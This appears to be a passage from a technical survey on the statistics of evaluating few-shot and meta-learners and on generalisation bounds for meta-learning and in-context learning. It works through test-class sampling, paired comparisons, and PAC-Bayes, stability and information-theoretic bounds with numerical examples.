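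In one comparison on traffic signs, the usual procedure found that DINO, an image network trained without labels, did significantly better after fine-tuning than CLIP with a nearest-prototype rule, but the paired test found it significantly worse. Lafargue and colleagues infer that a method can do better on a particular dataset but worse on the underlying distribution. However, both evaluations drew on the same photographs, and pairing cannot change which method has the higher average. The different mix of traffic signs better explains the reversal. Fine-tuned DINO also led CLIP with logistic regression by 1.2 points when photographs were reused, and trailed it by 2.1 points when they were not.

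Pairing also affects the choice between more tasks and more queries, because it removes much of the variation between tasks and so noise in individual answers makes up more of what remains. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging several answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Lafargue and colleagues assumed that the best number of queries for estimating a single accuracy was also best for estimating a paired difference, and using that number raised the count of clear winners only from 94 to 97.

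When a learner's actions involve randomness, results can differ noticeably between runs of the same system. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests language-model agents on customer-service tasks, with several attempts at each. It computes an interval by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times, keeping all attempts at a task together because they share a goal and an environment. An unchanged agent, run again on the same tasks three days later, had the same average success, but the interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points.

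### Drawing the test classes again

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of held-out classes. Setlur and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on a comparison between a prototypical network and a ridge-regression learner, both trained on miniImageNet. They collected 120 ImageNet classes that neither learner had used in training or validation. Over all 120 classes, the learners' accuracies differed by 0.5 points. The researchers then drew 20 of the 120 classes at random, as if designing a new benchmark, and repeated this 100 times. For each draw, they compared the learners on 20,000 tasks, enough to make the noise from sampling episodes very small.

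In 15% of the draws, the worse method scored higher. In another 25%, the better method led by more than one point, at least twice its true lead. Setlur and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger pool, more test classes and learners trained on more classes.

| Test classes | Pool | Training classes | True difference | Wrong method wins | Lead too large by over 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
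| 20 | 120 | 64 | 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 20 | 552 | 64 | 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 20 | 552 | 64 | 1.0 | 10% | 12% |
| 160 | 552 | 64 | 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| 20 | 552 | 351 | 0.5 | 9% | 15% |
| 160 | 552 | 351 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% |

With 160 test classes, the wrong method never won in 100 draws, although a true rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that. Because 160 classes are 29% of the pool, the draws overlapped considerably, which makes the results look somewhat steadier than they would with an unlimited supply of classes. Most of the improvement still comes from having eight times as many classes.

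The choice of classes matters even more when estimating a single method's accuracy. The accuracy of one prototypical network had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across draws of 20 classes from the 120, or a margin of about ±4.9 points. Setlur and colleagues report margins of about ±0.15 points for miniImageNet because they treat the 20 test classes as fixed. The final round of the MetaDL contest had only 15 test classes, so the winner's score of 40.2% ± 0.95 is even less informative about performance on other classes. The winner's 4.5-point lead over the runner-up is more reliable, because both entries were tested on the same 15 classes.

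Language benchmarks have the same problem when many questions come from one source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school maths problems made from templates, each of which yields many variants. For a small maths model, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but it contained the model's average over the full collection 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with 10.

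Resampling the templates instead of the problems helps, but not enough when there are few templates. With 10 templates, an interval computed this way contained the target 85% of the time. For a programming benchmark with tasks from just two software projects, it did so 53% of the time. Qiu therefore takes the variation between sources from earlier results. Qiu used data from 15 other maths questions to predict that moving from 100 templates to 10 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The correction worked well for average accuracy, but for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the corrected interval still contained the target only 76% of the time with 10 templates.

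### A protocol

The following steps combine these results for someone who wants to test a few-shot learner or compare several.

1. **Decide what should count as new.** It may be new episodes from the same photographs, new photographs of the same classes, or new classes. The usual interval covers only the first.
2. **Choose the number of classes before the number of episodes.** Per-class results from an earlier method show how much classes differ, and therefore how many the test needs. If the expected lead is about half a point, 20 classes are too few.
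3. **Draw the list of episodes once and run every method on it.** Bragg and colleagues recommend publishing the result of each episode, so that others can run paired tests against a new method later.
4. **Set the number of queries by what is scarce.** If photographs are scarce, use few queries per class. If adapting to a task is expensive, use many.
5. **Compute the interval over the units that should count as new.** For new classes, one simple way is to divide the test classes at random into separate groups of five, average many episodes within each group, and treat each group average as one observation. With 160 classes there are 32 groups and the multiplier is 2.04. With 20 classes there are four groups and it is 3.18. For questions that belong to separate passages, Miller gives a formula for a clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it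 was three times the ordinary one.
6. **Compare methods by their differences on the same units.** With more than two methods, allow for the number of comparisons, since 135 tests at the 5% level would produce about seven false winners even if all methods were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all of them together.
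7. **Run a random learner more than once.** Average its answers within each task before computing the interval, and don't count repeat attempts as new tasks.
8. **Print the number of classes, photographs and episodes next to the margin**, and state which of them the margin treats as random.

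## Bounds on the loss on a new task

Tasks held out for testing can't be used for training, and someone with data on only 30 diseases may have none to spare. Learning theorists have therefore looked for bounds on the population loss that require only the training tasks. This is difficult because the meta-learner selected its learner for doing well on those same tasks.

Suppose 1,000 learners all guess at random on yes-or-no tasks with one query each. Over 100 training tasks, a typical learner gets about 50 right, but the luckiest gets about 66. A meta-learner that picks the luckiest has a training-task loss of about 0.34 and a population loss of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the picked learner because the learner must be chosen before anyone sees the scores. A valid bound must account for every learner the meta-learner might have picked.

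### A finite list of candidates

The simplest case is a meta-learner that picks from a list of K learning algorithms, A₁ to A_K. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a line-by-line proof for ordinary learning. Maurer extends the result to meta-learning by replacing single examples with whole tasks. In training episode t, candidate A_k has average query loss z_t.

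1. The expected value of z_t is L(A_k), the candidate's expected loss on a new task. This line uses the *common Q*: the training tasks and the new task must have the same distribution.
2. For any s > 0, the expected value of exp(s Σ(L(A_k) − z_t)) is the product of T separate expected values, one per task. This line uses *independence*.
3. Each of these factors is at most exp(s²/8). This line uses *boundedness*, here a loss between 0 and 1.
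4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that L(A_k) exceeds the training-task loss by ε or more is at most exp(Ts²/8 − Tsε). The best choice, s = 4ε, gives exp(−2Tε²). This line needs no further assumption.
5. The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the probability.
6. The probability that at least one of the K candidates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2K exp(−2Tε²). This line requires a list that nobody changed after seeing the tasks.

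Setting the last expression equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all candidates at once,

$$|\hat L(A_k)-L(A_k)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

The bound holds for every algorithm on the list, including the chosen one, however the meta-learner chose it. For the 1,000 guessers and 100 tasks, the bound on the gap is 0.23 at δ = 0.05, and the luckiest guesser's gap is about 0.16.

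With K = 1,000,000 candidates, 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most √(17.5/2,000), or about 0.09. For a learner fixed in advance and tested on 1,000 held-out tasks, the bound is about 0.04. Allowing for a million candidates only about doubles the bound, because it depends on K only through its logarithm.

If Q changed halfway through training, lines 2 to 6 would still hold for the average expected loss over the old and new distributions, but this average would no longer be the expected loss on the next task. Without independence, line 2 fails, and treating T as the amount of evidence overstates it. Without a fixed range, the factors in line 3 can be arbitrarily large.

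The formula is also hard to use for neural networks because K is so large. A small network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power 3,200,000 possible settings, so ln K is about 2.2 million. Bounding the gap by 0.1 would then require about 111 million independent tasks. Most later work therefore replaces ln K with a smaller quantity.

### Baxter's theorem and its price

Baxter allows infinitely many candidates by counting only those that differ noticeably. His candidates are hypothesis spaces, and L\*(H) is the expected loss of the best function in the space H. Theorem 2 of his paper considers a table of T tasks with m examples each, and requires

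$$T\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

$$m\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{T\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_T(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, L\*(H) exceeds its estimate from the table by at most ε for every space H in the family.

C is the *capacity* of the family, a count based on the distance between its spaces. The distance between two spaces is the difference between the lowest losses they can reach on a task, averaged over the tasks that Q produces. For a given Q, the capacity at resolution r is the smallest number of reference points such that every space lies within r of one of them. Since Q is unknown, Baxter takes the largest such number over all possible Q. C_T is a similar count for the average loss of T functions, one per task, that all come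 from the same space.

For ε = 0.1, the resolution is about 0.003. If the capacity at that resolution is 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires

$$T\ge 25{,}600\times\ln 160{,}000\approx 307{,}000$$

tasks, with at least 6,400 examples of each, or about two billion examples in all. The finite-list formula, with 1,000 candidates, needs only 530 tasks for the same ε. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and most of the difference comes from the constants.

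Even so, this isn't a few-shot guarantee, because L\*(H) is the loss once the best function for the new task has been found. Baxter's separate theorem for learning that task within the chosen space requires at least 28,000 examples at the same ε and δ, however small the space. Maurer's version of the theorem bounds the population loss directly. With a capacity of 1,000, it requires half as many tasks, about 145,000, but at least 189,000 examples of each.

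The theorem is more useful for showing how the required numbers of tasks and examples scale. Baxter shows that when tasks share a set of neural-network features, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the complexity of the possible feature sets. The number of examples needed per task falls as tasks are added, towards the number that would suffice if the features were already known.

### Algorithms that no single task can sway

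Counting candidates ignores how the meta-learner chooses among them. Maurer's other approach measures how much its choice depends on any one task. A meta-learner is stable if leaving out one training task hardly changes the learner it returns. Let β′ be the largest change this can cause in the returned learner's average loss on any set of m examples. Let β be the largest change in the loss on any single example when the learner loses one of its own m examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

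$$L(A)\le\hat L_{\text{fit}}(A)+2\beta'+(4T\beta'+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}+2\beta.$$

Here L̂_fit is the average loss on the examples the learner fitted. The bound is useful only if β′ shrinks faster than 1/√T.

The argument requires independent tasks, bounded losses and both kinds of stability for every possible dataset. The stability requirement rules out some common methods, such as copying the label of the nearest stored example. This method has L̂_fit = 0, because each example is its own nearest neighbour, but Maurer points out that it may generalise badly. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, meets the stability requirement. If inputs have length at most 1 and outputs lie between 0 and 1, its β is 2/(λm), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

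With λ = 1, β′ = 1/T, 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the terms that depend on the number of tasks add up to about 0.20. The 2β term adds 0.008 if each task has 500 examples, but 0.8 if each has five, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* that this last term disappears if the meta-learner scores each episode on queries separate from the examples it adapted to. MAML and prototypical networks do this. Reptile, a relative of MAML, scores the adapted weights on the same examples used to adapt them, so its bound keeps a term proportional to 1/m however many tasks it trains on.

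For meta-learners trained by gradient descent, Al-Shedivat and colleagues derive the stability from the training procedure, assuming a smooth loss and step sizes that shrink over time. The bound falls as 1/√T but grows with the number of training steps, and its numerical value cannot be calculated because its constants are unspecified. They warn that these constants probably depend on the support sets, so small support sets may still weaken the bound even though m does not appear in the formula.

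### Paying for departures from a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds work with weights on the candidates instead of a count. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing any data, the analyst gives the candidate algorithms weights π, which add up to 1. After training, the meta-learner returns new weights ρ, and users draw an algorithm at random according to ρ. The price is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

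$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\sum_A\rho(A)\ln\frac{\rho(A)}{\pi(A)}.$$

If π spreads its weight evenly over K algorithms and ρ puts all its weight on one, the KL divergence of ρ from π is ln K, as in the finite list. If π had given that algorithm a weight of 1/100, the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6, which is smaller when K is above 100. The bound still holds if the prior is a poor guess, but it is looser.

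Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, introduced the meta-learning version. Within each task, a fixed learning rule starts from a prior p over predictors and returns a distribution q_t fitted to the data of task t. Across tasks, the meta-learner learns which p to start from, so in their case π and ρ are weights on priors. With equal sample sizes, the bound is

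$$L(\rho)\le\hat L_{\text{fit}}(\rho)+\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{T\sqrt m}\right)\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\frac{1}{T\sqrt m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\|p)+c,$$

where c depends only on T, m and δ. At δ = 0.05, c alone exceeds 1 when there are 14 tasks or fewer. The guarantee covers predictors drawn at random, though for their linear classifiers, switching to a fixed predictor at most doubles the error.

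Every quantity on the right-hand side of the bound can be computed from the training data, so a meta-learner can minimise the bound directly. Amit and Meir developed a training procedure of this kind for neural networks in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2018). In such methods, the learned prior supplies the network's starting weights and penalises movement away from them.

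Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, put the weights on learning algorithms instead of priors. Their bound therefore also covers learned features and learned optimisers, which the earlier form could not express. One version is

$$L(\rho)\le\hat L_{\text{fit}}(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(4\sqrt T/\delta)}{2T}}+\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\rho}\sqrt{\frac{D(A)+\ln(8mT/\delta)+1}{2mT}}.$$

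D(A) is the sum of the T fitted predictors' divergences from a shared prior, plus a penalty for choosing that prior from the data. We call the two square roots the task term and the example term.

In a test on binary classification tasks with two-dimensional inputs and five examples per task, this bound fell below 1 with 10 tasks. Five earlier bounds were above 1 with fewer than 20 tasks. But a value just below 1 is a weak guarantee when random guessing has an expected loss of 0.5. At δ = 0.05, the two square roots add up to at least 0.84 for 10 tasks of five examples, even if every divergence is zero.

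The gap between guarantee and performance is just as clear for neural networks. Zakerinia and colleagues trained on 10 digit-recognition tasks with 600 images each, then measured the error on 20 new tasks with 100 images each. When the tasks assigned different labels to the digits, their method had an error of 7.9%, compared with 13.7% for Amit and Meir's method and 19.6% for learning each task separately. With this amount of training data, the bound at δ = 0.05 cannot be lower than 0.56.

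The measured improvement came from letting the starting weights differ from the weights that the penalty favours. This did not help when the tasks differed in the order of some pixels, where both methods had an error of 9.9%. On the label tasks, training with two bounds published in 2022 left the error at about 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits. A bound can be useful for training even if it gives no useful guarantee, but newer bounds are not always better for training.

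### Too few tasks or too few examples

Pentina and Lampert stress that more tasks do not make up for too few examples per task, or vice versa. The true loss on each training task remains uncertain if there are few examples of it, even with unlimited tasks, while unlimited examples of a few tasks still leave uncertainty about which tasks the task distribution Q will produce next.

The table applies the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues at δ = 0.05. It assumes that the meta-learner has picked one of a million equally weighted algorithms and that fitting each task gives a divergence of 2, about the same as picking one of seven equally weighted predictors. It leaves out the penalty for choosing the shared prior.

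| Tasks | Examples per task | Total examples | Task term | Example term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

For the same half a million examples, the bound is three times as tight with 1,000 large tasks as with 100,000 small ones. This is a poor basis for designing a training set, because the example term comes from using L̂_fit, which scores the learner on examples it has already fitted. If each of the 100,000 small tasks keeps one of its five examples as a query, the finite-list formula for a million candidates gives a gap of at most 0.009. Having few examples per task then no longer widens the gap, but it still raises the loss, since a learner with four examples makes more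 mistakes than one with 400.

In *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, Farid and Majumdar (2021) use PAC-Bayes to handle uncertainty across tasks and uniform stability to handle uncertainty within tasks. Their bound is tighter when the learner adapts quickly.

### What the learned weights reveal about the data

Information-theoretic bounds measure how much the learned parameters reveal about the training data. Let U be what the meta-learner has learned across tasks, such as MAML's starting weights, and let W be the parameters fitted to the individual tasks. The *mutual information* I(U, W; data) is zero if the parameters are independent of the data and large if one could reconstruct much of the data from them. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, include the following bound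 as a special case:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(U,W;\text{data})}{Tm}}.$$

This result holds even for an unbounded loss, provided that large values are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. A loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with σ = 1/2. However, the result bounds only the gap averaged over random draws of the training set, not the gap for the particular set used. The information is also infinite for many deterministic procedures, such as one that always returns the unique minimiser of a continuous loss.

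Wen and colleagues give this bound a rate of 1/√(Tm), whereas the earlier bound of Jose and Simeone has a rate of 1/√T + 1/√m. Taken at face value, the new rate means that more examples per task (m) could make up for having fewer tasks (T), which contradicts Pentina and Lampert.

The formula for the whole dataset does not hold in general. Suppose each task has a single answer, yes or no with equal probability, and all its examples have that answer. The meta-learner sees one task, stores its answer and repeats it for every new task. Its training-task loss is 0 and its population loss is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 however many examples it sees. The stored answer contains ln 2 of information about the data, so the formula bounds the gap by 0.59/√m, which is 0.42 for two examples and 0.06 for a hundred. The bound fails because the formula assumes that the examples are independent, but examples of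 the same unknown task are correlated.

Wen and colleagues' preferred version of the bound averages one square-root term per example, each containing the information about that example. In the yes-or-no case, it gives 0.59 for every m, which is consistent with the true gap.

In another bound from Wen and colleagues, the information term stays finite. Each training task is paired with a second one, and a coin toss decides which is used. Examples are paired and selected in the same way. The bound depends on how much the learned parameters reveal about the tosses. When losses lie between 0 and 1 and the training-task loss is zero, the population loss, averaged over training sets, is at most the average information per example divided by ln 2. In the yes-or-no case, the stored answer reveals the toss only when the two tasks have different answers, which happens half the time, so the bound is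 exactly 0.5, the true loss. Wen and colleagues describe the bound's rate as 1/(Tm), but here it does not fall as m grows, because the information per example stays the same.

### Faster rates when the training loss is small

A coin that lands heads half the time gives more variable results than one that almost never does. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this, but *fast-rate* bounds take it into account by measuring the distance between two error rates q and p as

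$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With 1,000 tasks and a million equally weighted algorithms, the task term alone gives a margin of 0.10 in the usual form of the bound, whatever the loss. The fast-rate form limits kl(q, p) to 0.0217, where q is the average true loss on the training tasks and p is the loss on a new one. If q is 0, p is at most 0.021, which is a fifth of the usual margin. If q is 0.3, p can be as high as 0.40, so the margin is the same as in the usual form.

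Fast-rate bounds for multiple tasks used to require the same number of examples in each task, but data from real users and hospitals seldom meet this condition. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) shows that applying the existing type of proof to tasks with different sample sizes gives a rate that depends on the smallest task. If 99 tasks have 1,000 examples each and one has 10, the bound is as loose as if all had 10. The slower-rate bounds depend on the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which is about 500 here.

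Their solution is to give each task its own distance, weighted by its number of examples m_t, and to limit the sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\,\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_t,L_t\big)\le\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}}+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\big(2\sqrt{m_t}\big).$$

L̂_t and L_t are the observed and true loss on training task t, and KL_total is the combined divergence from the priors. A task with few examples no longer loosens the guarantee for a task with many. A numerical search then finds the highest average true loss that satisfies the inequality, and a similar step extends the result to new tasks. When losses are small, the margin for new tasks falls as 1/T + 1/m instead of 1/√T + 1/√m.

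When tasks differ in size, Zakerinia and Lampert recommend weighting them equally if each task is a customer to be satisfied, and by size if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall.

The computed improvements are modest. Zakerinia and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into tasks with three classes each and fitted a pretrained image network with 5.5 million parameters. With tasks weighted equally, the bound on the average error fell from 0.307 to 0.270, while the version governed by the smallest task gave 0.347. For tasks with ten classes from CIFAR-100, where the observed error was larger, the bound fell only from 0.595 to 0.591. All these bounds apply to new images from the training tasks, so a guarantee for new tasks would have to add the task term.

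Their experiment with 953 real tasks, which had between 102 and 22,530 examples, supports the same conclusion. With tasks weighted equally, the fast and slow bounds were similar on the original data. The fast bound became tighter than the slow one once the researchers made the problems easier by adding a little information about the correct label to the inputs.

### A small gap is not a benefit

A bound on the gap, however tight, does not show that meta-learning helps. A meta-learner can have a gap of about zero and still do no better than an ordinary learner given the same support set. Konobeev and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier theory, whose bounds on the gap need further work before they can show a benefit. Measuring the benefit requires knowing how well the best possible meta-learner could do, and this depends on Q.

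They work it out for linear functions with Gaussian weights. Let d be the number of weights, τ their standard deviation across tasks, σ the standard deviation of the noise and m the number of examples of the new task. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, then even with infinitely many earlier tasks,

$$\text{expected squared error}-\sigma^2\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{m/d+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

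In the earlier example of estimating a patient's resting pulse, d is 1 and single readings have a standard deviation of 10. The left-hand side is then the squared error in estimating the true pulse. The table shows what data from other patients can contribute when the new patient has one reading.

| Standard deviation of true pulses between patients | Squared error from the patient's own reading | Lowest squared error with unlimited earlier patients |
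|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 100 | 90 |

Given enough patients, a meta-learner scored on separate readings could have a gap close to zero in all three rows, but the benefit ranges from a hundredfold reduction in error to a reduction of only a tenth. The benefit also shrinks as the patient's own data accumulate. With four readings, the errors in the middle row become 25 and 20.

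With finitely many patients, not knowing the average pulse adds to the error. In the middle row, with one reading from each of T patients, including the new one, the best unbiased method has a squared error of 50 + 50/T, which is 100 for the new patient alone and 55 for ten patients. Konobeev and colleagues prove that no method can reliably reduce the 50/T term by more than a factor of about 26, and that none can reduce the 50 at all.

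These results hold only for linear functions with Gaussian weights and noise, and they assume that τ and σ are known. In simulations where the learner had to estimate both, its error still approached the lower bound as the number of tasks grew. On exam results from 139 schools, two meta-learners beat ordinary regression, but the more sophisticated one did barely better than the simpler one.

For other kinds of task, nobody has a formula for the best achievable loss, but the chosen learner can be compared with an ordinary one. If the ordinary learner is among the K candidates, the finite-list bound covers its loss too. With a million candidates and 1,000 training tasks, the bound then implies that the chosen learner has lower expected loss on a new task if it leads by more than 19 percentage points on the training tasks. Maurer instead compares the chosen algorithm with the average candidate.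 With the same numbers, his argument applied to query scores requires a lead of 13 points, with 90% confidence, but the average candidate is easy to beat. If only two learners are compared on 1,000 held-out tasks, Hoeffding's inequality requires a lead of about 9 points, and a paired test usually requires a much smaller one.

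## Bounds for in-context learners

The bounds so far apply to any procedure that selects a learner by its results on training tasks, and pretraining a transformer on prompts is such a procedure. Each setting of the network's weights gives a different rule for turning the examples in a prompt into a prediction, so training chooses one learning algorithm from a very large class. The new difficulty is that a prompt with m examples supplies m overlapping predictions instead of one support set and a separate query set, and a bound has to account for how much evidence these predictions contain.

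### One prompt, m predictions

In pretraining, the transformer first predicts y₁ from x₁ alone, then y₂ from x₂ and the first example, and so on. With S_t^(i−1) for the first i − 1 examples of task t, Li and colleagues define the training-task loss as

$$\hat L(A)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(A(S_t^{(i-1)})(x_{ti}),\,y_{ti}\big).$$

Every example serves as a query once and then joins the support set for all later predictions.

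Training on all m positions makes a practical difference. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 6.4 million linear functions with 40 examples each, and it learned linear regression. Transformers trained on only ten of the 40 positions, such as the first or last ten, did not learn it, even at those ten positions.

### How much one example can matter

The m losses from one prompt are not independent, because the first example affects every later prediction, and a misleading one may make them all worse. Li and colleagues limit this effect by assuming stability, meaning that replacing any one of the m examples in a prompt changes the expected loss on the next query by at most K/m, for some constant K. An average behaves this way. Changing one pulse reading from 60 to 100 moves the average of ten readings by 4 beats per minute and the average of a hundred by 0.4. They also assume that the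 loss lies between 0 and 1 and is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the prediction.

The proof follows the expected average loss of one prompt while its examples appear one at a time.

1. Before any example appears, this expectation is the learner's true loss on the task, averaged over prompt lengths.
2. Example i settles the loss on its own prediction. Since that loss lies between 0 and 1, the average over m predictions moves by at most 1/m.
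3. Example i also becomes part of the context for later predictions. A prediction based on j examples moves by at most K/j, and adding these up over the rest of the prompt moves the average by at most about (K ln m)/m.
4. After the last example, the expectation has become the observed average loss.

At each step, the expected change is zero, given everything that has appeared so far. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. Its steps may depend on one another, but they still tend to cancel, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far they can drift. Over T independent tasks there are mT steps, so for a fixed learner the observed loss differs from the true loss on those tasks by roughly

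$$\frac{1+K\ln m}{\sqrt{mT}}.$$

A simpler proof would treat each whole prompt as one observation, which gives 1/√T. The martingale argument improves on that only if 1 + K ln m is smaller than √m. K must be below about 1.4 with 40 examples per prompt, and below about 4.4 with 1,000.

### The stability of real transformers

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with D layers meets the stability condition. If the loss changes by no more than the prediction does, the constant is

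$$K=2\big((1+\Gamma)e^{\Gamma}\big)^{D},$$

where Γ limits how strongly the network's attention can depend on the content of the examples. *Attention* is the step in which each position in the prompt takes a weighted average over the positions. With Γ = 0, all weights are equal and K is 2. Even then, a prompt needs more than about 100 examples before the martingale bound beats the simpler one.

K grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues argue that this is less prohibitive than it looks, because versions of the language models GPT-2 and BERT have only 12 to 48 layers. But with Γ = 1, K is already about 1.3 billion at twelve layers, which no realistic prompt is long enough to offset. The theorem also assumes that no layer can enlarge its input and that the model lacks the skip connections that let information bypass a layer in standard transformers.

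This K is only an upper limit, and a trained network may be much more stable. To check, Li and colleagues replaced one example in a prompt with a random input and a label with the wrong sign. They did this for linear functions, linear functions that use only three inputs, decision trees and small neural networks. In all four cases, the damage shrank as the prompt grew beyond a certain length. The prompts were too short to show whether it shrank as fast as 1/m, and the test used a random replacement rather than the worst possible one. For linear functions, training on noisy labels made the transformer more stable.

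Some transformers are unstable. Li and colleagues give the example of an attention layer whose query matches one earlier item in the prompt and is unrelated to the others. Once Γ reaches about ln m, changing the matching item changes the output by at least a third as much, however long the prompt is. The layer in effect looks up the matching item and copies it. Maurer's stability condition rules out copying the nearest stored example for the same reason.

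### New prompts and new tasks

The argument so far covers one fixed algorithm. To cover whichever algorithm training selects, Li and colleagues count algorithms much as Baxter counts hypothesis spaces. Let C be the smallest number of reference algorithms such that every algorithm in the class makes nearly the same predictions as one of them. On new prompts from the training tasks, the selected algorithm's loss exceeds that of the best algorithm in the class by at most about

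$$(1+K\ln m)\sqrt{\frac{\ln C}{mT}}.$$

On new tasks, its loss can be higher again, by up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln C}{T}}.$$

The second formula doesn't contain m. Its value doesn't fall with longer prompts or with more prompts from the same tasks, which agrees with Pentina and Lampert's point that more examples do not make up for too few tasks.

For a neural network, ln C is roughly the number of trainable weights, which is 9.5 million for the transformer in these experiments. If we ignore K and the logarithms, limiting the first quantity to 0.1 would take about 24 million tasks with 40 examples per prompt, and limiting the second to 0.1 would take 950 million tasks.

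The factor of m in the first formula is still useful because a good learner may need different methods at different prompt lengths. For example, it might use a simple rule after three examples and a more flexible one after thirty. If there are H methods to choose from at each of m lengths, there are H^m combinations, and ln C is m ln H. The m cancels, leaving √(ln H/T), apart from the factor with K. Without the extra m in the denominator, the number of tasks needed would grow in proportion to the prompt length.

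### What the linear experiments found

In experiments by Li and colleagues, transformers needed far fewer tasks than these formulas suggest. They trained transformers on T linear functions of d inputs, with d equal to 5, 10 or 20 and T equal to d², 2d² or 5d². They generated unlimited prompts from each function, so only the number of tasks was limited. When T/d² and m/d were held fixed, the loss on new functions was almost the same for all three values of d. For example, 125 functions of five inputs gave nearly the same curve as 2,000 functions of 20 inputs.

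Network size hardly affected the loss on new functions. For five inputs, transformers with 0.15, 1.2 and 9.5 million weights had similar losses, although the bound for the largest is about eight times as loose as for the smallest. Li and colleagues suspect that gradient descent leads all these networks towards an algorithm that depends only on the training functions, but they have not proved it. The evidence also comes from only one family of functions in three dimensions.

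The d² pattern is surprising because a statistician who knows that the functions are linear only has to estimate how their weights vary across tasks, which takes a number of tasks proportional to d. In a simulation with 20 inputs, this method was close to the best possible after 60 tasks, whereas the transformers trained on 400 to 2,000. The bound therefore greatly overstates how many tasks a transformer needs, but the transformer still uses more than necessary.

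The difference in loss between training tasks and new tasks depends on how often each task recurs in training. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used 2,000 to 50,000 training functions of five inputs and generated only one prompt of ten examples from each. The loss on new functions was almost the same as on new prompts from the training functions, probably because a single short prompt gives the network little chance to memorise a function.

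They also trained on just 20 functions of five inputs, with weight vectors of equal length, and grouped new functions by their distance from the nearest training function. The loss rose steadily with this distance.

### Distance from the best possible prediction

A bound on the gap does not show how close a learner is to the best achievable result, as Konobeev and colleagues objected. Wakayama and Suzuki address this for in-context learners with their decomposition of the loss. Write f for the task's function and g_k(x) for the posterior mean at query x after k examples. Under squared loss, measured against the noise-free value f(x), the learner's expected loss after k examples is

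$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(S^{(k)})(x)-g_k(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid S^{(k)})\big].$$

The first term is the Bayes gap and the second is the posterior variance, which no model can remove. Expanding the square also produces a third term, but it averages to zero because g_k(x) is defined as the average of f(x) given the prompt.

The Bayes gap can be close to zero on linear functions with noisy outputs. Li and colleagues found that, after training on 32 million functions, their transformer matched the error of the best possible method, ridge regression with the right penalty.

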